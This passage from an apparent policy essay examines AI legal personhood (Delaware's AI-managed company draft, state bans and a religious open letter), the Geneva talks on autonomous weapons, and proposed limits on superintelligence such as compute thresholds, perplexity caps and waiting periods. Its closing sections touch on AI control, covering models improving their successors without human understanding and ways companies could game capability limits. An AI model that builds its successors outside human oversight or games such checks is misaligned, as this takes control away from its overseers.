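| European Parliament resolution | 2017 | Suggests considering "electronic persons" | Request, not taken up |
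| Idaho law | 2022 | Denies AI personhood | Enacted |
| North Dakota law | 2023 | Excludes AI from the definition of a person | Enacted |
| Utah law | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Enacted |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | 2025 | Denies AI personhood and bars it from managing companies | Proposed |
| Delaware resolution | 2025 | Orders a plan for a sandbox | Enacted |
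| Delaware draft bill | 2026 | Creates companies managed by AI agents | Proposed, not introduced by mid-November |

The draft would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which could sue and be sued, exist indefinitely and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. An AI agent would manage it "without routine human supervision or intervention". To allow this, the draft counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where that word refers to the company's manager.

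Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, which could be a human being or an ordinary Delaware business, but not the agent. During the trial, the member would have to be a business. One AIC could not be the member of another, although an owner might get around this by putting an ordinary company between them. The agent would gain no protection. Its owner could change its "structure, abilities, and training", and would have to be able to shut it down when the trial ended.

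The draft would therefore change liability more than ownership. Suppose a chain of shops forms an AIC with $1 million to sell heaters, and the heaters start fires that do $5 million of damage. If the AIC were an ordinary subsidiary, victims could try to collect the rest from the chain by showing that the subsidiary was merely its instrument or its agent. The draft bars both arguments if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. The chain would still be liable if it had used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or had let it do business that the chain should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the bill seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI might do.

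The protection may be weaker than it sounds. An AIC counts as adequately capitalised only if, among other things, its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum that the secretary of state sets. Another section requires the owner to add money whenever needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this section could make the chain pay for the fires, which is hard to reconcile with the provision that an AIC's debts are its own. A court would have to decide which section prevails.

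The drafters also address the difficulty of tracing how a neural network reached a result, which troubled the Vatican. A victim often has to prove what a defendant knew or intended. The draft would remove the need to examine the network by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent human being would have foreseen.

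Much would depend on the officials in charge. The secretary of state would chair the committee that admits businesses to the trial and appoint two of its ten voting members. Companies' records would be exempt from public-records requests, and rejected applicants could not appeal. The current secretary, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, promoted the plan in an article with John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that she would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

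### Would Utah's ban apply?

Utah's law has most of the parts of a testable rule. It forbids any government body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Applying the rule to government bodies is sensible, since only a government can make something a legal person. A breach would take the form of an official decision, such as a registration certificate or a court ruling that lets an AI system sue in its own name. The law creates no special body to check compliance, so the courts do this when someone brings a case.

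The marker works well for a chatbot that applies for a licence, but badly for a Delaware AIC that wants to open a shop in Salt Lake City. American states normally recognise one another's companies, and the AIC's lawyers would argue that the legal person is the company, not the software that manages it. Utah's list includes "artificial intelligence" but not companies run by it, so a judge could reasonably decide either way. The same is true in Idaho and North Dakota.

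The Ohio bill would address this case directly by forbidding an AI system to serve as a company's manager. An official could identify the manager from the company's own documents. But a human manager who approved whatever the software proposed, like the bank employee who signs four hundred loan refusals a day, would satisfy the rule.

### The letter of December 2026

The Faith Family Technology Network, which opposes the Delaware plan, published an open letter, "Against Personhood for AI", in early December 2026. *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (Christian, 2026) describes the network as a coalition begun in 2025 and sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation in Virginia. The network brings together religious leaders, technologists and policy writers every week. Michael Toscano, who helps run it, says in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging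 the AI Boom* that AI developed "without reference to the wisdom of religious communities" will not be good for people.

Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting ‘AI personhood’* (2026) gives nearly 150 and WORLD more than 200, perhaps because more people signed later. Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI* counts fifteen Catholic bishops, including the archbishops of San Francisco and Denver. Protestants, Jews and Muslims also signed. Some people from the industry signed too, but their rank is unclear. InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) mentions senior figures at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, while Christian refers only to OpenAI "staff members" and Catholic World Report names a former Microsoft executive.

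The signers object that Delaware and Argentina "are debating proposals to grant legal personhood to AI-run companies", and they call AI personhood a "category error". They say that imitating human traits is no basis for personhood, and that AI systems are "made, not born" and "are not rights-bearing persons". They write that personhood belongs to living beings, and many of their traditions trace it to an immortal soul or a breath of life from God.

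The signers also give practical reasons. According to InfoVaticana, they fear that AI companies will escape responsibility for their products, that romances with machines will seem normal, and that equating intelligence with personhood will dehumanise people with mental disabilities. They ask society not to let corporate and technical interests diminish human personhood. That appeal is no more precise than the Vatican's, but the signers have two particular proposals in mind, and a Delaware legislator could act on the appeal by voting no.

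### The image of God or the unpaid bill?

The theological argument gives the signers less support than they need on companies, which are also made rather than born and have no soul. Bishops do not object when a state lets a company own property, and many dioceses are themselves legal persons. If only living beings could be legal persons, Delaware would have to abolish more than two million existing businesses.

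"Made, not born" can't be a complete test of moral personhood either. Catholic bishops believe that an unborn child is already a person, and they would surely say the same of a child grown entirely in an artificial womb. The phrase makes sense as shorthand for Gilbert Meilaender's distinction between begetting and making. But that distinction concerns human worth, which the Delaware draft doesn't offer to AI agents, whose owners could retrain them at will.

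The signers could answer that a company is a way for people to act together, so those people supply the moral standing the company lacks. The European experts made a similar argument in secular terms. An AIC would still have a human being or an ordinary company as its owner, but no human would need to decide what it does. This objection to delegation is stronger than the argument about souls.

American companies also show how a legal status created for convenience can come to include rights that few of its creators had in mind. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that companies have a constitutional right to spend money on political advertising, and in 2014 it let some family-owned companies claim a religious exemption from a health-insurance rule. If an AIC inherited such rights, software could choose which political messages to pay for. Anyone who cares about self-government has reason to oppose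 that, whether or not they are religious.

The worry about liability doesn't rest on religious belief, and how strong it is depends on the details of the law. The Delaware draft protects an AIC's owner, who may not be the company that built the AI. It also preserves the owner's liability under other laws for personal conduct. Delaware could also require every AIC to carry insurance, and a victim might then be better off than someone suing an ordinary business with no money.

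The letter's conclusion rests on both grounds, but they support different rules. A believer who thinks only creatures in God's image can be persons wants a permanent prohibition, while someone who fears that victims will go unpaid wants one only until their compensation is secure. Their alliance would be temporary, like the one behind the American cloning commission's proposed law.

The two remaining worries have little to do with the Delaware plan. People with mental disabilities would have reason to fear a law that made intelligence the test of personhood, but an AIC would get its status by filing a form. As for romance, Idaho has denied AI personhood since 2022, and this does not stop teenagers there from having romantic relationships with chatbots. A law about companion chatbots would address that worry more directly. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would have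 forbidden companies to offer AI companions to minors. It would also have required chatbots to tell users that they are not human, a disclosure close to the one proposed in the 2020 Rome Call. Companies could enforce the age limit only by asking every user for proof of age.

### The case for some legal status

Supporters of AICs think that legal status would make AI easier to control. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat Nay's 2023 argument that no law in several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company already. If so, refusing to recognise AI-run companies would leave them unsupervised. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune (2026) that registering these companies would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

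That would help if an AI agent were doing business with no identifiable owner. But the people who release such an agent are the least likely to register it, deposit capital and open their records to the state. Customers can already sue a respectable business that uses AI, so an AIC would mainly add protection for its owner. The trial itself is easier to justify, because Delaware would learn how often AI managers break contracts or the law, with each test limited to 24 months and a power to dissolve any company that misbehaved.

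### Could an AI system have interests of its own?

The Delaware plan is designed entirely to benefit owners and customers. Another argument for legal status is based on the interests of the AI system itself. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. It does not claim that any current system is conscious or has such interests. But if one did, a rule that permanently treated it as an object would allow people to do great harm to it and its many copies.

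The signers of the December letter would reply that an artefact deserves only as much respect as other artefacts. They may be right, but no experiment can confirm it. Alan Turing argued that God could give a soul to a machine, which should make believers hesitate to rule out that possibility permanently.

There is also a religious reason to limit how people treat machines that have no inner life. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* quotes the theologian Jordan Wales, who fears that if lifelike robots teach us to treat every humanoid body as a commodity, "we will be trained to be slaveholders". This concern could justify a law against selling robots built to be abused, without giving the robots any rights.

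Legislators can refuse AI legal personhood without deciding whether it is conscious. Animals can suffer, and every American state punishes cruelty to them, but none treats a dog as a legal person. Utah's ban on AI personhood would permit a similar law against cruelty to AI. The Ohio bill would make such a law much harder to pass because it declares AI systems nonsentient, and a legislature has no means of determining whether that is true. The Warnock committee was more careful about the embryo, declining to say when personhood begins and considering instead how embryos should be treated.

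A cruelty law for AI would still need a sign of suffering that inspectors could check. A vet can examine a starved dog, and people can recognise its distress because dogs have bodies and nervous systems much like ours. A chatbot's plea for mercy would be no better evidence than its request to join a church.

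## Has the objection produced a ban on weapons that choose whom to kill?

Legislators who deny AI legal personhood can still let it make decisions about people, including whether to kill them. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, since 2014. As of December 2026, they have neither agreed on a ban nor formally begun to negotiate one.

The moral objection is to weapons that choose which people to kill. Some other autonomous weapons are already in service and cause little controversy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of warship defences that detect and attack incoming missiles on their own.

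### However accurate the machine

The objection is that nobody may leave the decision to take a human life to a weapon that cannot understand the decision or answer for it, however accurate the weapon is. Campaigners usually add that such weapons will hit the wrong people and will break the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering. Better engineering might one day solve those two problems, but it could not remove the moral objection. Suppose a drone correctly identifies an enemy soldier asleep in a trench and kills him. The laws of war allow this, but the objection still applies because no human decided that this man should die.

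It is harder to say exactly what a human has to decide. If a commander sends drones into a valley to attack anyone carrying a rifle, the commander has chosen the place and the description, but the drones choose which people to attack. If choosing a description is enough, many autonomous weapons already satisfy the objection. If it isn't, the objection may also condemn much ordinary artillery fire, because an officer who shells a trench does not know who is in it either. The best answer is probably that the officer judges one place at one moment, while the commander's judgement goes out of date as the drones keep searching, since a shepherd with a rifle might enter the valley three hours later.

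The main reply to the objection is that accurate machines might kill fewer civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they would not shoot out of fear or anger. The United States and Russia both used a version of this argument in 2026. An ICRC (2026) advocacy paper answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it does not show that a more accurate weapon would kill as many people as a less accurate one in the same battle.

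Suppose soldiers capturing a town would kill 30 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Anyone who still insists on using soldiers, including the religious leaders who wrote to Congress in April 2026, has to accept 20 more civilian deaths. They could reply that the comparison assumes the same number of battles, and that 40 civilians would die if machines made attacks so easy that an army captured four towns instead of one. But that is an argument about consequences, and it would fail if the number of attacks stayed the same.

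### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for different types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Even so, in 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before such lasers had come into wide use.

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, belongs to the Convention. It spoke against autonomous weapons at the first expert meeting in 2014 and submitted a paper in 2015 giving reasons to prohibit them. In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists the Holy See among the speakers that November. It is hard to credit the Church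 with starting the argument, because secular groups were at least as early. Human Rights Watch and others launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013.

The heads of the UN and the ICRC now use moral language very close to the Church's. In October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments for specific prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons in the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. They renewed the call in August 2026, warning in a text published by the ICRC that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". According to PBS, neither organisation had confirmed any use of such weapons in battle. Leo XIV made his own appeal on 30 October, giving target lists as an example of decisions that people must not delegate.

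By then a group of government experts had agreed on a text. They had been instructed to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). They finished on 4 September 2026, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The elements require a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch a weapon off where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

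Governments disagreed about how much they had achieved. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records the group's chairman calling the elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

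The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's documents, compares the main proposals with the decision:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
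| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The draft's wording grew weaker overnight. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

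JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The conference did make a little progress, because the experts will now write the instrument itself instead of a list of its elements. They must also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. But they too work by consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate in 2026 can refuse again in 2028.

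Most governments want to go further. A Stop Killer Robots campaign update is titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority, called on the Convention's members to move to negotiations. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 states voted in favour, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China.

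The majority could write a treaty somewhere else, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined, a problem supporters of a worldwide ban on research cloning also faced.

### What the proposed rules would forbid

The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, asked for bans on two categories: weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that directly target human beings (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that weapons that target people would endanger wounded and surrendering fighters. It adds that police forces might also use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

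The ICRC (2026) proposes limits on all other autonomous weapons. The table pairs its proposals with markers an inspector might use.

| Proposed rule | Possible marker | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | The kinds of target the software accepts | An update could add people later |
| No unpredictable weapons | Results of repeated trials | A test range is not a battlefield |
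| Limited duration | Time between activation and shutdown | The army keeps the log |
| Limited area | The weapon's recorded positions | Jamming can falsify them |
| Use only where there are no civilians | Surveillance before the attack | Civilians move |
| A human can intervene and switch it off | Delay between the command and the shutdown | An enemy can block the signal |

The limits on duration and area are the easiest to test. For example, a rule that no weapon may search for more than 30 minutes would work much like the 14-day limit on embryo research. It would also help protect the shepherd in the valley, because the commander's information would be at most half an hour old when the weapon stopped searching.

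The ban on targeting people covers less than the moral objection does. A weapon that attacks only tanks also kills their crews, yet the ICRC would restrict it rather than prohibit it. Someone who believes that a machine may never decide to kill would have to oppose it. The compromise makes sense for lawmakers because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant, and the weapon does not have to recognise raised hands as a surrender, but the crew's lives are no less important.

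### One minute for each target

Many campaigners and governments want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. According to Reaching Critical Will, one delegation at talks early in 2026 wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control. It can be very hard to tell from outside whether a person is meaningfully in control.

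Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an operator has to approve each one before a drone attacks. She has one minute per target to look at the images, consider who else might be in the building, and judge whether the target is worth the risk to them. She makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If the software is wrong one time in ten, six of the targets each hour are mistakes, and she has to pick them out from 54 that look much the same.

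Something like this may already have happened. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person marked for attack in Gaza by a system called Lavender. According to the magazine, they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts examined targets independently. Stop Killer Robots (2026) links to the report in a briefing that calls for a treaty.

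A record of the operator's approvals would show only that she pressed a button. An inspector could check how long she spent on each target, and a law could require at least five minutes, which would limit her to 12 an hour. But she could let most of that time pass without examining the target. The inspector could also count refusals. An operator who refused none of 480 targets would appear to be approving them without review, though her software might have chosen them well, and a commander could easily order her to refuse a few.

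Planted mistakes would be a better marker. Airport security software inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage to test whether staff are paying attention. An army could similarly add false targets, such as a school bus labelled as a troop carrier, to the operator's list and block any attack on them. Rejecting nearly all of them would be good evidence that she understood what she was approving, but if she approved most of them, she would not be in control in any useful sense. Accountability would also require a law making her or her commander liable for each approval.

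This test could serve as a rule if some body could carry it out. An army's own inspectors might do so, but few governments would show their targeting software to foreigners. According to 日本時事新聞, the September elements do not cover cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. A government could argue that an operator with one minute per target decides both, so its system is not an autonomous weapon.

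### National policies and company terms

Government policies are mostly no more precise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, a procedural rule that is easier to test. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones.

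AI companies can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that ruled out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

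OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The terms it published bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a human decision on each attack. Anthropic's limit was stricter, but the company would have had trouble detecting a breach, because a supplier may see little of how officers use its model on a classified network.

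A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, drawing on the Church's teaching about human responsibility for killing. Their reasons differed from the company's. Amodei had argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. More reliable models would therefore remove his objection but not the Church's. The brief cannot have been the reason for Anthropic's limits, because the company set them before the scholars filed it.

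## Has the objection produced a testable limit on building superintelligence?

Rules on autonomous weapons restrict military uses of AI, but no country had banned companies from building superintelligence by December 2026. The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and solid public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The statement now has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition.

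### The two conditions

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names three religious figures among the signers: the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Kim warned against a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests he might accept superintelligence developed within such parameters. Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. But he too was objecting to machines "that nobody knows how to control", a phrase evangelical leaders had used in their letter to President Trump five months earlier.

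The statement's first condition is about safety, and the second addresses the complaint that a few companies are deciding for everyone. Neither mentions God. Someone who believes that only God may make such a being can still sign, because the statement calls for the ban they want, but they would have to leave the coalition if both conditions were met. Another signer, Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

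*How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, a 2026 essay by Benanti, makes the fullest religious case for the two conditions. He argues that nobody should develop superintelligence without "a broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build advanced AI safely and controllably, along with "clear public consent". This goes further than Pope Leo XIV's best-known statements, which do not ask for a pause. Benanti fears "a new, lifeless authority", which people could create by building systems they cannot control or by handing too many important decisions to AI. He isn't worried that engineers will create a rival to the human person because, like the Vatican, he believes that an algorithm cannot have a soul.

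His conditions address only part of that fear. If scientists agreed that people could control the systems, the first danger would be much smaller. But if people have no right to hand certain decisions to a machine, neither scientists nor voters can give them that right. Benanti partly deals with this by adding prohibitions that no vote could lift, such as a rule that AI must never make lethal decisions.

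Benanti also sets a slightly weaker condition than the statement does, since he requires a consensus only that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, not that they *will*. Scientists might well agree that a careful company could do it while doubting that the companies now racing each other would.

### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

Neither text names a person or body to decide when scientists and the public have agreed. A national academy of sciences could poll researchers every year and treat, say, 90 per cent agreement as a consensus, but it would first have to choose whom to ask. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reports that Brian Patrick Green, a member of the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, thinks the judgement of the people closest to the technology "should be very respected". Many of those people work for the companies that would profit if the answer were yes,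 but a poll that excluded them would lose much of the available expertise.

A similar condition has failed before. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing wanted "broad societal consensus" but did not say how to measure it, and He Jiankui went ahead without that consensus three years later.

The only measurement of public support so far is a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the opposition, because he counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, presumably including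 people with no opinion.

A referendum would be more reliable than a poll by campaigners, but American voters could not consent on behalf of people in India or Kenya, who would also have to live with the result.

The ban's scope is also unclear. The statement's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the announcement requires it to do so only on "most" such tasks. A system that was better than every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but wrote worse novels than the best human novelists might be superintelligent by the second definition and not by the first. An examiner could apply either definition only after a system had been built. To stop a company before then, a law needs a criterion that officials can measure before or during training.

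### Counting the arithmetic

Legislators have already adopted one such marker, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It depends mainly on two things: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. This gives a simple estimate:

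training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13), at about six operations per parameter per token, takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. It would cover this model, which exceeds that threshold by 20 per cent. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and this model uses 12 times that. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold. In California, developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. In the EU, developers must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

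Training compute has some of the advantages of a count of days. A company can calculate it before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. A large training run is also hard to hide. On chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the model above would occupy 100,000 chips for about five weeks, and an inspector could tell from the electricity bill alone that a large operation had taken place.

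A limit based on training computation can miss capable models, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halved the computation needed for a model that now takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, an equally capable model would need only 6 × 10^25, and California's law would no longer cover it.

| Model of equal ability | Operations | Compared with California's line | Compared with the EU's line |
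|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 times | 12 times |
| After efficiency doubles once | 6 × 10^25 | 0.6 times | 6 times |
| After efficiency doubles four times | 7.5 × 10^24 | 0.075 times | 0.75 times |

If efficiency doubled every year, a model this capable would fall below California's threshold after about three months and the EU's after just over three and a half years. This is already a practical worry. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The employee, speaking personally, thought that greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

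Training compute also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. California's count includes later rounds of training, but a model given an hour may solve a problem it could not solve in a minute, with no further training.

### Scoring the predictions

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a more direct marker of ability, proposing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. If the probability were always one tenth, its perplexity would be 10. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss.

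According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gave a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Unlike compute, log-perplexity reflects gains in the efficiency of initial training, because a company that learns to train better on the same chips gets a lower score.

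But perplexity captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant by rewarding good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it. He thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. He also fears that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Although Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Kaplan published his own company's loss curve too and offered to collaborate on shared measures.

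OpenAI's own figures support Mowshowitz's first objection. He points out that GPT-5.2's perplexity was little better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. If governments had agreed in 2023 to ban any model with a perplexity much better than GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. It compares 19 models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, because companies that could no longer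 improve the first stage of training would put more effort into everything else.

He also gives an example of how a company might cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a Z, but it could be brilliant at everything that doesn't need one. An inspector would notice that trick, but companies might find others that are harder to spot.

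On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, said this amounted to having no limits.

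That verdict is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman did suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body could do the checking. But the proposed speed limit has no number, so it binds nobody, and OpenAI cannot violate its own proposal until the companies agree on one.

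### Waiting periods and permission

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements. One is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

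*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this limit on itself. The limit on embryo research is also 14 days, presumably by coincidence, and an outsider could check Anthropic's limit in much the same way. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. An evaluator could look up the date training ended and search the company's records for the model's first use in research.

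The wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so the evaluator would also have to decide which models do. A company could avoid the rule by making many improvements that each seemed too small to count. It could also describe a project as safety research even if the results would also make its next model more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how long such rules would delay AI development. Using its model, the group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the leading companies kept to it throughout. Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but the group expects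 that to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised that estimate to 85. He wants the driver to stop. The waiting period is the most testable of the new proposals, but a company could obey it at every step and still build superintelligence.

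Amodei would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, whether the company planned to sell it or only use it internally. Lifland supports this but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

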